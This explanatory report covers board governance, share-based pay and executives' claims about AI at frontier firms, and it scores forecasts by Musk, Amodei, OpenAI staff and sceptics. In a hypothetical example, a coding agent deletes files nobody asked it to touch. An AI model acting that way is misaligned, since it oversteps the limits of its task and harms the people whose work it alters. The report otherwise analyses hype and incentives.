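# Board governance and incentives behind AI hype at frontier AI firms

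## Who governs a frontier AI firm and what counts as an overclaim

A frontier AI firm is a company that develops the most capable general AI models. Examples include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, which the rocket company SpaceX acquired in February 2026. These firms raise and spend very large sums because they expect their models to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. Outsiders cannot easily check how close that goal is, so investors, customers and governments rely on what the firms' executives tell them. Those executives often gain when their audience believes them. The company's board of directors has the formal power to restrain an executive who promises too much.

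### What a board does

Boards exist largely because of what economists call the agency problem, in which a person who acts for others may have interests that differ from theirs. For example, a mechanic who inspects a car also earns money from repairing it, and a driver who knows little about cars has no good way to tell whether a recommendation for new brakes is honest. Shareholders are in a similar position. They own the company, but its executives know far more about it and have their own pay, jobs and reputations to consider.

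The usual remedy is for shareholders to elect directors who watch the executives for them. In the US state of Delaware, whose law governs Anthropic, the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* places a corporation's business under the direction of its board unless the charter provides otherwise. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, lists a board's main tasks in its principles of corporate governance, and four bear directly on hype. The board selects and, when necessary, replaces the chief executive, and it sets executives' pay. It also oversees major capital spending, which at a frontier AI firm means chips and data centres, and what the company discloses to investors and the public. A chief executive who wants to announce that AGI is two years away, and to order computing power on that assumption, therefore needs directors who will go along with both.

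Directors have a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to put the interests of the company and its shareholders ahead of their own. *The Delaware Way*, Delaware's plain-language guide to its corporate law, divides this duty into loyalty and care. Loyalty bars directors from using their position for personal gain, and care requires them to make informed decisions and critically review the information managers give them.

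Courts enforce these duties lightly. Under Delaware's "business judgment rule", judges do not second-guess even a decision that turns out badly if most of the directors had no conflicting interest in it and acted carefully and in good faith. Judges step in over carelessness only when it amounts to gross negligence, and a company's charter may free directors from paying damages even then. Failures of oversight are just as hard to punish. As the law firm Akin Gump explains in *Does AI Care About Caremark?* (2026), a 1996 Delaware ruling made directors liable only for a "sustained or systematic failure", such as having no reporting system at all.

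This leniency is sensible because shareholders want companies to take risks. But it also means that a board that approves an enormous data centre because of an AGI forecast has little to fear from the courts if the forecast fails, provided the directors had no personal stake in the deal and asked reasonable questions first. Non-executive directors may struggle to ask good questions because, as the OECD notes, they do not typically have the same access to information as managers. A director who doubts a claim about a new model must often judge it from tests that the chief executive's own staff designed and ran. The OECD suggests letting directors consult outside experts at the company's expense.

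### Independence, control and public benefit

An independent director is one without close ties to the company or its managers. Definitions vary by country, but they commonly exclude employees, relatives of executives and anyone who receives money from the company beyond a director's fee. Independent directors may still own shares, and one with a large holding profits when rising expectations lift the share price, much as an executive does.

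Stock exchanges normally require listed companies to have a majority of independent directors, but they exempt a "controlled company", which Nasdaq (2009) defines as one in which a single person, group or company holds more than 50% of the votes for electing directors. SpaceX claimed this exemption before its first public share sale. According to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which described the company to prospective investors, Class B shares carry ten votes each and elect a majority of the board, and Elon Musk holds enough of them to control the result. Musk is also chief executive and chairman. Only Class B holders can remove him from those posts, so he can lose them only by voting to give them up, as fund overseers pointed out in a letter reported by Fortune (2026). The Council of Institutional Investors (CII), an association of large shareholders, objected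 that the arrangement has no end date. CII (2026) prefers extra voting rights that expire unless each class of shareholders votes to extend them.

The OECD accepts that a controlling owner can reduce the agency problem, because someone with a great deal at stake will watch the managers closely. That does not work where the controlling owner is also the chief manager, as at SpaceX. SpaceX's directors still owe duties to all the shareholders and can advise or object, but they cannot credibly threaten dismissal. Anthropic also counts as a controlled company, but according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), trustees with no financial stake will generally elect most of its directors.

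Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation (PBC), a type of for-profit company. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires a PBC's directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in the charter. In principle this gives a board a reason to prefer an accurate statement to a lucrative one, but the law does little to compel that choice. A director satisfies the duty with any informed and disinterested decision that a person of ordinary, sound judgement could approve, and owning the company's shares does not by itself make the director an interested party. Members of the public cannot sue to enforce the duty. Shareholders can, but only if they hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. The company must report to its shareholders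 on its public benefit every two years, but it need not publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it.

### Hype, overclaims and their neighbours

Hype is a rise in shared expectations about a technology, whether or not those expectations prove right. Many writers include exaggeration in the definition. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, follows the linguist Emily Bender in using "AI hype" for overstatements of what AI does. An advantage of the neutral meaning is that it also covers expectations that rise for good reasons. For example, a firm that publishes a sober, accurate account of a startling result will create a great deal of hype.

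An overclaim is a statement stronger than the evidence its maker had at the time. Suppose a company has a coding agent, an AI system that writes software with little supervision. Engineers test it on 200 tasks from the company's own code, each about a day's work for a skilled person. The agent finishes 120. In nine runs it also deletes files nobody asked it to touch. The chief executive reads the results and then speaks to investors.

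| Version | What the chief executive says | How it compares with the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | "Our agent finished 190 of the 200 tasks." | The chief executive knows that the number is 120. |
| Overclaim | "Our agent can do a software engineer's job." | The test covered one-day tasks in one company's code, and the agent failed 80 of them. |
| Honest forecast that fails | "Our last three versions finished 60, 90 and 120 tasks. If that continues, the version after next will finish about 180, but it may not continue." | The trend is real and the doubt is stated. The version after next finishes 140. |
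| Puffery | "Our agent is the most exciting colleague you will ever have." | No test could show this to be true or false. |
| Understated risk | "Our agent finished 120 of the 200 tasks, with a few minor hiccups." | The count is right. The "hiccups" are the nine runs with deleted files. |

A speaker who sincerely believes a claim is not lying but can still be overclaiming, because an overclaim doesn't depend on what the speaker knows. The executive in the second row may be one such speaker. The distinction matters here because the industry attracts enthusiasts.

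Whether a statement is an overclaim depends on the evidence available when it was made, not on the outcome. If a new version of the agent can do an engineer's whole job eighteen months later, the statement in the second row was still an overclaim at the time. The speaker may have been lucky or shrewd, and one who is right this way many times deserves some credit for judgement. The executive's failed forecast was sound when it was made, and its failure doesn't change that. Had the executive promised investors that the later version would *certainly* finish 180 tasks, that would have been an overclaim, because the same three data points could not support certainty.

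Puffery is praise too vague for a court to treat as a factual claim. Talk about AGI is often borderline puffery because the term has no settled meaning. Leach quotes OpenAI's definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", alongside one from Google about mimicking the cognitive abilities of the brain. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, points to a third, from an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, which defines AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits. A system could meet one of these definitions without meeting the others. "AGI is two years away" is therefore a testable forecast if the speaker has said which definition applies, and is otherwise close to puffery.

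Understating a risk is the opposite of overclaiming, but it can serve the same ends. Akin Gump advises public companies to avoid both AI washing, which means misstating what a firm's AI does or how much of it the firm uses, and inadequate disclosure of the dangers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) accuses Anthropic of the second in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He found that the filing only briefly mentions existential risk, the possibility that AI destroys humanity or its future, and concluded that the company was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". This is one reader's judgement of tone, and proving the charge would take evidence of what Anthropic's managers believed and left out.

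Sceptics can overclaim too. An outside critic who claimed, based on the 120 finished tasks, that the agent "cannot do real engineering" would have gone as far beyond the evidence as the chief executive did.

### AGI as "deep hype"

Sociologists who study hype are less interested in single statements than in how a promise keeps attracting money and attention over many years. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) gives the fullest such account for AGI. With ordinary hype, expectations climb when a product appears, and within a few years people can see whether it worked. "Deep hype" attaches to a promise so large and distant that nobody can check it in the present. Belsunces Gonçalves describes AGI as "perpetually positioned as just beyond reach", like nuclear fusion and quantum computing.

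Belsunces Gonçalves attributes AGI hype mainly to uncertainty, and counts nine kinds. Four concern AGI itself: what it is, what it would be used for, when it will come and how it would make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics. Each leaves room for a promise. A doctor, a general and a fund manager can each imagine a different benefit from a technology that might do anything, and so support the same project, whereas a technology with one narrow purpose, such as insulin, either works or visibly fails. An open arrival date also helps sustain the hype, since it can be near enough to make investment urgent and far enough off that no deadline passes. The uncertainty is given shape by what Belsunces Gonçalves calls "sociotechnical fictions", imagined futures that circulate in company blogs, technical papers and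 public hearings, and borrow authority from the science around them. Frightening futures promote AGI as well as hopeful ones do, because both present it as unavoidable and its developers as the people to deal with.

Venture capital investors back young companies that may not profit for years, so they need a persuasive picture of the future, and Belsunces Gonçalves argues that they encourage founders to overpromise. Their investment then makes the promises look more credible. In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion, in what was then the largest private funding round for any technology start-up. The AI Now Institute describes the same pattern as AGI's "market-boosting function", in which the prospect of AGI makes spending on ever larger computing facilities look justified.

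An obvious problem for this account is that AI advanced very fast in 2026 and several claims that had looked bold came true. It is hard to describe AGI as "always just out of reach" when it has come visibly closer. Even the forecasts that Belsunces Gonçalves collected don't keep moving further away. In 2011, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave AGI a 50% chance by 2028. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2024 that it could come as early as 2026 or much later. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, named 2030. These dates differ, but they all get closer as time passes. The argument about money has also weakened. Belsunces Gonçalves wrote that AGI had no clear path to profit, but by Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's filing, the company had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, earned with models that fall short of most definitions of AGI.

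Belsunces Gonçalves also goes beyond the evidence in calling AGI a fiction "precisely because it is not technically feasible". Nobody had shown that in 2025, and the same paper elsewhere describes feasibility as a matter of strong controversy. Doubt was reasonable at the time. The AI Now Institute cites a 2025 survey of nearly five hundred AI researchers in which 76% thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. But the majority's doubt does not prove that AGI is impossible, and that majority looks much less secure after 2026.

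The argument about vagueness still holds because faster progress has not produced an agreed definition of AGI. A firm can still announce AGI early or change the definition to delay its arrival, whichever is more profitable. The account of how promises attract money does not depend on the promises being false, but it is weaker as proof of cause. Belsunces Gonçalves worked from a selection of public statements and did not test whether bolder promises bring in more money, or whether executives change their forecasts when they need funds.

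### Who gains when expectations rise

Executives have the most direct stake. Bloomberg Tax's *SpaceX Filing Reveals $4.28 Billion Loss, Musk's Tight Grip* (2026) reported that Musk could receive as many as 1 billion additional shares for meeting goals that include a settlement of a million people on Mars. Employees who own shares also gain. SpaceX set aside up to 5% of the shares in its offering for certain employees and for people its executives chose. They could buy at the offering price, an opportunity that is worth most if enthusiasm raises the share price afterwards.

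Whether investors gain from hype depends on whether they are buying or selling. Anthropic's filing provides for existing shareholders to sell alongside the company, and every dollar that high expectations add to the share price goes from a new shareholder to an existing one or to the firm. Shareholders who plan to sell soon may therefore like hype as much as the chief executive does, which complicates the idea that a board protects shareholders from executives. Suppliers benefit even sooner. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and the chip makers and data-centre owners with such contracts profit from high expectations long before anyone learns whether those expectations were right.

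Politicians gain a project to associate themselves with, as when President Trump endorsed Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI data centres. Legislators also learn about AI largely from those who sell it. Leach studied six US Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024 and found that the 21 witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry.

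## How executives' claims have compared with outcomes

People who gain from high expectations may still be right. One way to find out is to compare their claims that gave a date, or that anyone could check, with what happened and with the evidence they had at the time.

### Full self-driving

Elon Musk has the longest record of promises with deadlines among the people who run frontier AI firms. Most of them concern plans for driverless cars at Tesla, the carmaker he also heads.

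| Date | What Musk promised | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | "complete autonomy in approximately two years" | End of 2017 | Tesla's cars still needed a driver. |
| October 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | Tesla did not make the trip in time. |
| February 2019 | A car that finds its owner in a car park and drives to the destination without help | End of 2019 | Tesla's cars still needed a driver. |
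| April 2019 | "over a million robotaxis on the road" | 2020 | Tesla opened its first robotaxi service in June 2025. |
| April 2025 | "millions of Teslas operating fully autonomously" | Second half of 2026 | Customers' cars still need a driver who supervises them. |
| June 2025 | A Tesla drives itself from the factory to a customer's home | 28 June 2025 | Tesla did this on time. |

Driverless Teslas now exist. The robotaxi service started in Austin with a safety monitor in the front passenger seat, and by November 2026 it ran autonomous cars in eight cities in Texas and Florida. This is an achievement, but it came more than five years after the date Musk gave and on a far smaller scale than he predicted.

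The earliest promises were bold guesses about an untried technology. By 2019 Musk had better evidence, and most of it was unfavourable. Tesla's cars could only assist a driver, and the trip to New York was more than a year overdue. Yet Musk overclaimed when he said of the February 2019 promise, "That is not a question mark", and again two months later when he promised the million robotaxis "for sure". His July 2023 forecast that Tesla's system would drive better than a human by the end of the year also failed, but it was more honest because he added, "I've been wrong in the past, I may be wrong this time". The promise that came true was made only weeks before its deadline.

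### AI that writes 90% of the code

Dario Amodei made his best-known forecast in March 2025. He said he thought AI would be writing 90% of code "in three to six months" and that in twelve months it "may" be writing essentially all code, according to the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025).

Amodei did not say whose code he meant. If he meant everyone's, his forecast was far off. Fortune (2026) put AI's share of code at most other businesses at about 20% to 40% in January 2026, ten months after the forecast. A more generous reading is that he meant Anthropic's own code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model, Claude, wrote a low single-digit percentage of merged code (code accepted into the company's shared codebase) before February 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026. The company's prospectus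 puts Claude's share of code contributions at over 90% for September 2026, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). So the forecast came true at Anthropic, but probably 14 to 18 months after Amodei made it.

Amodei's prediction of a rise from a few per cent to 90% within half a year was still an overclaim. He had reason to expect rapid growth, because Anthropic had just released a tool that let Claude write and run code by itself, but one new tool and a general trend could not support so narrow a range of dates. His twelve-month forecast was more careful because he used the word "may", which many people left out when they repeated the forecast.

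Amodei's statements after the deadline are harder to defend, because he was describing his own company rather than making a forecast, and could have asked for the figure. In October 2025 he told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all the company's code, Amodei replied that it was true "on many teams", but not uniformly. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by a researcher at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, estimated that the true share of merged code was closer to 50%.

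Even the 90% for September 2026 is easy to misread because the company does not specify what counts as a contribution, as Montoro (2026) points out in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*. Anthropic also says in the prospectus that the average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, but that does not mean 45 times as much useful work. Earlier in the year, when the multiple was eight, Anthropic called it "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. By a separate, more modest measure, Claude led 26% of the company's research and development on its models in August 2026, according to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, where "led" means that it did most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision.

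### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI set a goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026. That month it announced in a post called *Research acceleration* that it had met it. The original goal was not an overclaim, since a company can aim for something without being sure of reaching it.

The announcement of success is difficult to judge because "intern" has no standard definition, and OpenAI decided for itself whether its system qualified. It published some evidence in November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. OpenAI estimated that AI agents working unaided in October completed 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Supervisors could disagree about whether that is good enough for an intern. The claim is plausible, but to check it, an outsider would need to know what OpenAI meant by "intern" when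 it set the goal.

### The Erdős problems

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, made a claim about mathematics that could be checked immediately. He wrote on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems and made progress on 11 more. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician, posed thousands of questions, many of them still unanswered. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician in Manchester, runs a website that lists about a thousand of them and marks each as open or solved.

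Bloom replied that the post was "a dramatic misrepresentation", as quoted in eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. On the website, "open" means only that Bloom does not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing solutions by searching the published literature. The Decoder reported that Demis Hassabis called the episode "embarrassing" and that the researchers deleted most of their posts and admitted the mistake.

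This was an avoidable overclaim, because the model's results were references to existing papers. An earlier post by another mathematician, Mark Sellke, had said more carefully that the problems were "listed as open". The Decoder reports that Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who also used the phrase "found solutions", knew what GPT-5 had contributed. By the time Bubeck backtracked the next day, about 100,000 people had seen his post, according to the AI critic Gary Marcus.

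Within three months of Weil's claim, a model did solve an Erdős problem. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that two amateurs in their early twenties, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728 in January 2026, and nobody could find an earlier proof. On Christmas morning they had announced a solution to a different problem, but they learned within hours that Erdős himself had solved it in 1977. Their mistake was much like Weil's, so people can make it without a commercial motive. But Barreto had qualified the claim with "to the best of our knowledge", and he afterwards urged everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully.

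In May an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. This time OpenAI published the proof, along with a paper in which nine leading mathematicians assessed it. One of them, Tim Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended it to one of the field's top journals "without any hesitation". OpenAI could therefore support its claim in May, but its earlier claim, in October, that GPT-5 had solved the ten problems was false, and the later successes do not change that.

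### Announcements that AGI has arrived

In March 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, told the podcaster Lex Fridman, "I think we've achieved AGI," while they were discussing whether an AI could run a company worth a billion dollars. In the extracts in Lockwood's *From Jensen Huang*, Huang called this "possible" and explained, "You said a billion, and you didn't say forever." TechSpot took him to be describing a momentary commercial threshold rather than a lasting human-level mind. Huang overclaimed even by that low standard, since he said only that an AI could meet it, not that one had. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (Kahn, 2026) notes that recent research papers had concluded the opposite and proposed new ways to measure AGI.

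Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was more guarded. In April he said he was "basically 70 to 80% there" on the way to AGI (Buntz, *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we're to AGI*, 2026). When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, he told reporters "I think we're there" but left readers to decide for themselves (The Next Web, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, 2026). He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era".

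Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) describes company demonstrations in which the model formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while it handled other tasks. It could also lay out a circuit board and draft a tax return. Brockman pointed to Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a test that compares AI with human performance. But Information Age reported that the foundation that runs the test was "not claiming that it is AGI". AI researcher Toby Walsh explained there that ARC-AGI-3 measures how well a system adapts to new problems but leaves out many other aspects of intelligence.

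Brockman's "we're there" was an overclaim by OpenAI's own definition of AGI, which requires a system to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A set of demonstrations and one test could not establish that. But Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, and presented his view as a personal belief. Taken as a belief about something so loosely defined, the statement is closer to puffery, because no result could prove it wrong.

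### Sceptics and the Leiden Declaration

Sceptics also made mistakes. After the Erdős posts, the Bloomberg columnist Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, rightly called Weil's claim misleading, but also wrote that OpenAI's path to super-intelligent machines was "looking ever fuzzier". The posts were good evidence of careless publicity but revealed almost nothing about how fast the models were improving. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, was more careful. He saw AI's most immediate use in mathematics as speeding up tedious work such as literature searches, with only "isolated examples of progress" on difficult questions. His assessment soon went out of date, but it was not an overclaim, because he was describing the models of 2025.

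The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026), published on 2 June 2026, advised policymakers, "Don't believe the hype", because technology companies have a strong commercial incentive to overstate what their products can do. It also objected to companies that announce results in press releases "on market timelines", often with no research paper, and that treat success at particular mathematical tasks as a measure of general reasoning. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration. The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* quoted Michael Harris, who co-wrote the declaration, as saying that the leading labs were using mathematics "to attract investment". SpaceX and Anthropic were preparing to list their shares at the time.

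Alper and colleagues said much less about AI's capability than about publicity. They warned that AI can produce convincing but faulty proofs, and that even computer-checked proofs can go wrong if someone mistranslates the problem into code. They did not name any problem that AI would be unable to solve, and they allowed that AI might already have opened "a significant chapter" in the history of mathematics.

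Anyone who forecast that AI would stay weak at mathematics would have been wrong within months. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, though mathematicians dispute who deserves the credit. In October it released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described that proof in a post called *The Mathocalypse*. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the best-known open problem in mathematics, followed in November.

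The first two came with versions that a computer had checked line by line, which addresses much of the worry about faulty proofs in these cases, although someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. The warnings about publicity are better supported. OpenAI's research figures even support the warning about general reasoning, because its agents failed more than half of those two-to-four-hour tasks the same month it released the Unique Games proof.

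"Don't believe the hype" was risky advice in June 2026. A minister who remembered only that slogan would have dismissed the companies' claims about mathematics just before much stronger results arrived. The declaration's fuller advice, to consult mathematicians, would have helped, because Gowers and others had already described in May how good the models had become.

### Why lists of predictions mislead

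People remember spectacular hits and misses and forget other predictions, so a list drawn from these episodes would be selective, whether it showed that AI executives always exaggerate or that they are right but early. Forecasters also remember their own predictions selectively. In the March 2025 interview, Amodei recalled predicting around 2019 that within five years models would earn billions of dollars and help people write code. Those were good predictions, but a listener had no way of knowing how many others he and his colleagues had made. Repetition also distorts counts of failed predictions. Musk's promises could count as more than twenty failures, or as one mistaken belief that he expressed more than twenty times.

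Vague terms let a speaker change the claim afterwards. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it", then a few days later called this "a spiritual statement, not a literal one" (both quoted in techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*). Sceptics can do the same, because "nowhere near AGI" is no easier to test than "we have AGI".

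If someone judging forecasts ignores their deadlines, almost any prediction of progress in a fast-moving field will eventually succeed. But enforcing deadlines strictly treats a forecast that comes true a month late the same as one that never does, so recording how late each one was is better.

A fair study would choose its sample before anyone looked at the outcomes. For example, it could take every dated statement about AI capabilities that the heads of five named firms made in 2025, in interviews, company filings and product launches, and do the same for a group of prominent sceptics. One researcher would record each claim's wording, definition, deadline and stated confidence without knowing the result, and another would then compare the claim with what happened. The study would also need forecasts from people with no stake in the outcome, because we can learn little about executives in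 particular from an outcome that surprised everyone. It would still miss executives who hide bad news by saying nothing.

Redwood Research shows how the scoring could work for a single forecast. The author interprets Amodei's "three to six months" as roughly a 65% chance that AI would write 90% of Anthropic's code within six months. That did not happen, so Amodei had in effect given the actual outcome a 35% chance. A rival who had given it 70%, twice as much, would score one "bit" better. The author estimates that his own view would have beaten Amodei's by a little over one bit, only about as much evidence as one correct call of a coin toss, but he had not published a full set of probabilities beforehand. He guessed that reaching 90% would take 9 to 15 months, which was much closer than Amodei's forecast but probably still slightly too early.

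The same author worries that this kind of criticism will discourage executives from making specific predictions, and promises to praise those who make meaningful short-term ones. A prediction with a number and a date can be publicly proven wrong, unlike a vague statement such as welcoming everyone to "the AGI era".

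## Why share-based pay rewards keeping expectations high

An executive who overclaims may be mistaken, but executives can also make money by overclaiming. Directors have some control over how much, because they decide how executives are paid.

Companies award shares to executives to reduce the agency problem, since a manager who owns part of the company has more reason to act in the owners' interests. The shares usually vest over several years, and an executive who leaves early gives up any that haven't vested. Many executives also receive stock options, which let them buy shares later at the price on the day the options were granted, so they make money only if the price rises.

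A share price depends on what investors expect. An executive can raise the price by building a better company or by persuading investors that the company will do better than they thought. Bad news about the company's future lowers the price at once, even if current earnings are unchanged. An executive with a large shareholding therefore loses money by being frank about such news.

### How a high share price can ruin a company

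The economist Michael Jensen described where this can lead in *Agency Costs of Overvalued Equity* (2005), written after the crash in internet and telecoms shares. He had co-written a founding paper on the agency problem in 1976.

Jensen defined a company's shares as overvalued when they cost more than the underlying business is worth, and he was concerned with large gaps, of 100% or even 1,000%. Such a company cannot, except by luck, perform well enough to justify its share price, because if it could, its shares would not be overvalued. Jensen compared the experience to taking heroin. At first nobody inside the company minds, as the chief executive appears on television, the managers' options gain value and investors are eager to supply more money.

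Eventually the managers realise that they cannot meet expectations. They could say so and let the share price fall, but according to Jensen (2004), an earlier draft of the paper, this would hurt shareholders, directors, managers and employees. A chief executive who proposed it could expect the board to answer, "If you can't do it, we will get someone who can." So the managers defend the price. They buy other companies with their expensive shares, which makes the firm appear to be growing, and they spend cheap capital on projects that excite investors but will probably lose money. Some end up falsifying the accounts.

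Jensen counted the harm to the sound business underneath an inflated share price as damage, but not the fall in the price itself, because the excess would have disappeared anyway. He guessed that the energy company Enron was worth about $30 billion when the stock market valued it at $70 billion. Its managers tried to protect the extra $40 billion with hidden debts and manipulated accounts, and destroyed the $30 billion as well. At the online retailer eToys, the chief executive, Toby Lenk, saw his shares reach $850 million on their first day of trading and told his finance chief, "This is bad. We're going to live to regret this." The company still built capacity for $500 million of sales. It never sold more than $200 million, and filed for bankruptcy 21 months after that first day of trading.

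These cases illustrate the argument but cannot prove it, because Jensen chose companies that had already collapsed. A company whose later performance justified a very high share price would not be on his list, and by his definition it was never overvalued. He also cited Moeller, Schlingemann and Stulz, who found that companies lost $240 billion in market value around the acquisitions they announced between 1998 and 2001, compared with $4.2 billion in all of the 1980s. The companies that lost the most had unusually high valuations and paid mostly in shares. But Jensen conceded that the same data were consistent with the buyers' earlier acquisitions having been good ones.

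Takeovers fixed many undervalued companies in the 1970s and 1980s because buyers could profit by improving them, but they cannot fix an overvalued company, because a buyer who removes the overvaluation loses money. Share-based pay gives managers a personal stake in the inflated price, so Jensen thought relying on it was "like throwing gasoline on a fire". He suggested stopping managers from cashing out in the short run. He also advised boards to talk to short sellers, investors who profit when a share price falls and so have a reason to look for bad news. But he doubted any pay scheme could solve the problem alone, and he admitted he had no satisfactory solution.

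### A model of hidden bad news

Benmelech, Kandel and Veronesi (2010), in *Stock-Based Compensation and CEO (Dis)Incentives*, worked out mathematically when a chief executive with share-based pay will hide bad news. The investors in their model are fully rational and know that the chief executive may be hiding something.

A firm in their model earns a return *z* on its capital *K*, but only up to a limit *J*, the most capital it can use profitably. Anything beyond *J* earns nothing:

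output = z × min(K, J)

The limit grows at a fast rate, *G*, until some random moment when growth drops for good to a slower rate, *g*. By working hard, the chief executive can make this moment likely to come later but cannot prevent it. Only the chief executive sees it happen. Shareholders cannot observe investment, so they judge the firm by its dividends, which are whatever output remains after investment. The chief executive receives a fixed number of shares, *η*, in each period and sells them immediately:

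pay = η × share price

An honest chief executive who saw growth slow would invest less and pay out the spare cash to shareholders. In the baseline case, capital earns 16% a year (*z*) and loses 1% of its value, and growth slows from 7% (*G*) to 1% (*g*). The dividend would rise from 8% to 14% of the firm's capital. The share price would still fall, and the chief executive's pay with it, because the lost growth matters more to investors than the extra cash.

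A dishonest chief executive keeps paying dividends as if the firm were still growing fast. At first this is easy because these dividends are smaller than those an honest one would pay, and the chief executive stores the spare cash in worthless projects. But the dividends must keep growing by 7% a year while the business grows by 1%. Later the chief executive has to pass up good projects and run down the firm's capital to pay the dividends. When the cash runs out, investors learn the truth, the share price crashes and the chief executive loses the job.

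The chief executive must therefore choose between high pay for a limited time and lower pay indefinitely. Concealment is an equilibrium, meaning that it is the chief executive's best choice even when investors expect it and price the shares accordingly, if

A × (1 − e^(−(β − G)h)) / (β − G) > (z − g − δ) / ((r − g)(β − g))

The left side is the value of concealment, where *A* is the share price relative to the firm's apparent size, *h* is the number of years the pretence can last, and *β* is the rate at which the chief executive discounts future pay. The right side is the value of candour, where *r* is the return investors require and *δ* is the rate at which capital wears out. With the baseline figures, the left side is about 12.6 and the right side about 11.8, so the chief executive hides the news. The number of shares, *η*, cancels out, so halving the award would not change the decision.

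Benmelech and colleagues found that the chief executive in their model conceals a slowdown for most of the values they tried. In the baseline case, the share price falls by an average of 59% when the truth comes out, compared with 28% if a hard-working chief executive admits the slowdown at once.

A board that approves share-based pay may still serve its shareholders well, even though the pay gives the chief executive a motive to deceive them. A chief executive on a flat salary would tell the truth but would not work hard, so growth would slow after two years on average instead of fifteen. At the start, the firm is worth 2.65 times its capital with share-based pay and concealment, but only 2.12 times with a salary and honesty. It would be worth 2.78 times its capital if the chief executive both worked hard and told the truth.

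The model probably overstates how long a deception can last. Its baseline figures imply 17 to 18 years, because shareholders in the model see only dividends. Investors in a frontier AI firm can also try its products and compare them with rivals' products. They still know much less than the firm's managers, and Benmelech and colleagues expect that gap to be especially wide in new, fast-growing industries that spend heavily on research.

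### Pay that rewards candour

The design that restores truthfulness combines shares with a bonus that rises when the bad news comes out:

pay = ω × η × share price + (1 − ω) × η′ × dividend

Here *ω* is the weight on shares and *η′* sets the size of the bonus. The shares reward hard work, and the bonus rewards candour because an honest firm pays out more cash once it has less to invest in. A 30% weight on shares works in the baseline case, and the right weight stayed below 40% for all the reasonable parameter values in the paper. The paper recommends especially little share-based pay at fast-growing firms, where a slowdown hurts the share price most. The bonus could also be a generous payment to a chief executive who leaves. This would get shareholders information they would otherwise receive too late, though it may look like a reward for failure.

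| Pay design | Does the chief executive work hard? | Does the chief executive admit bad news? |
|---|---|---|
| Flat salary | No | Yes |
| Shares sold at once | Yes | No |
| Equal yearly grants of shares that vest later | Yes | No |
| Cash value of shares, held back for years and lost if concealment comes to light | Only if hard work costs the executive little | Only if the delay is at least 11.8 years |
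| Bonus that depends on dividends alone | Rarely | Usually |
| Shares plus a dividend bonus | Yes | Yes |

Share options give executives more reason to conceal bad news, because a fall in the share price can leave the options worthless. Clawbacks, which force executives to return past pay, work if a court can distinguish concealment from honest bad news. If a fall in the share price is enough to trigger a clawback, executives who disclose bad news honestly are penalised too.

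Ordinary vesting fails to cure short-term thinking, though many people expect it to. A chief executive who receives shares every year soon has some vesting every year, so each year's income still depends on that year's share price. Founders may be in that position from the day their company lists its shares, because they already own so many.

### A worked example

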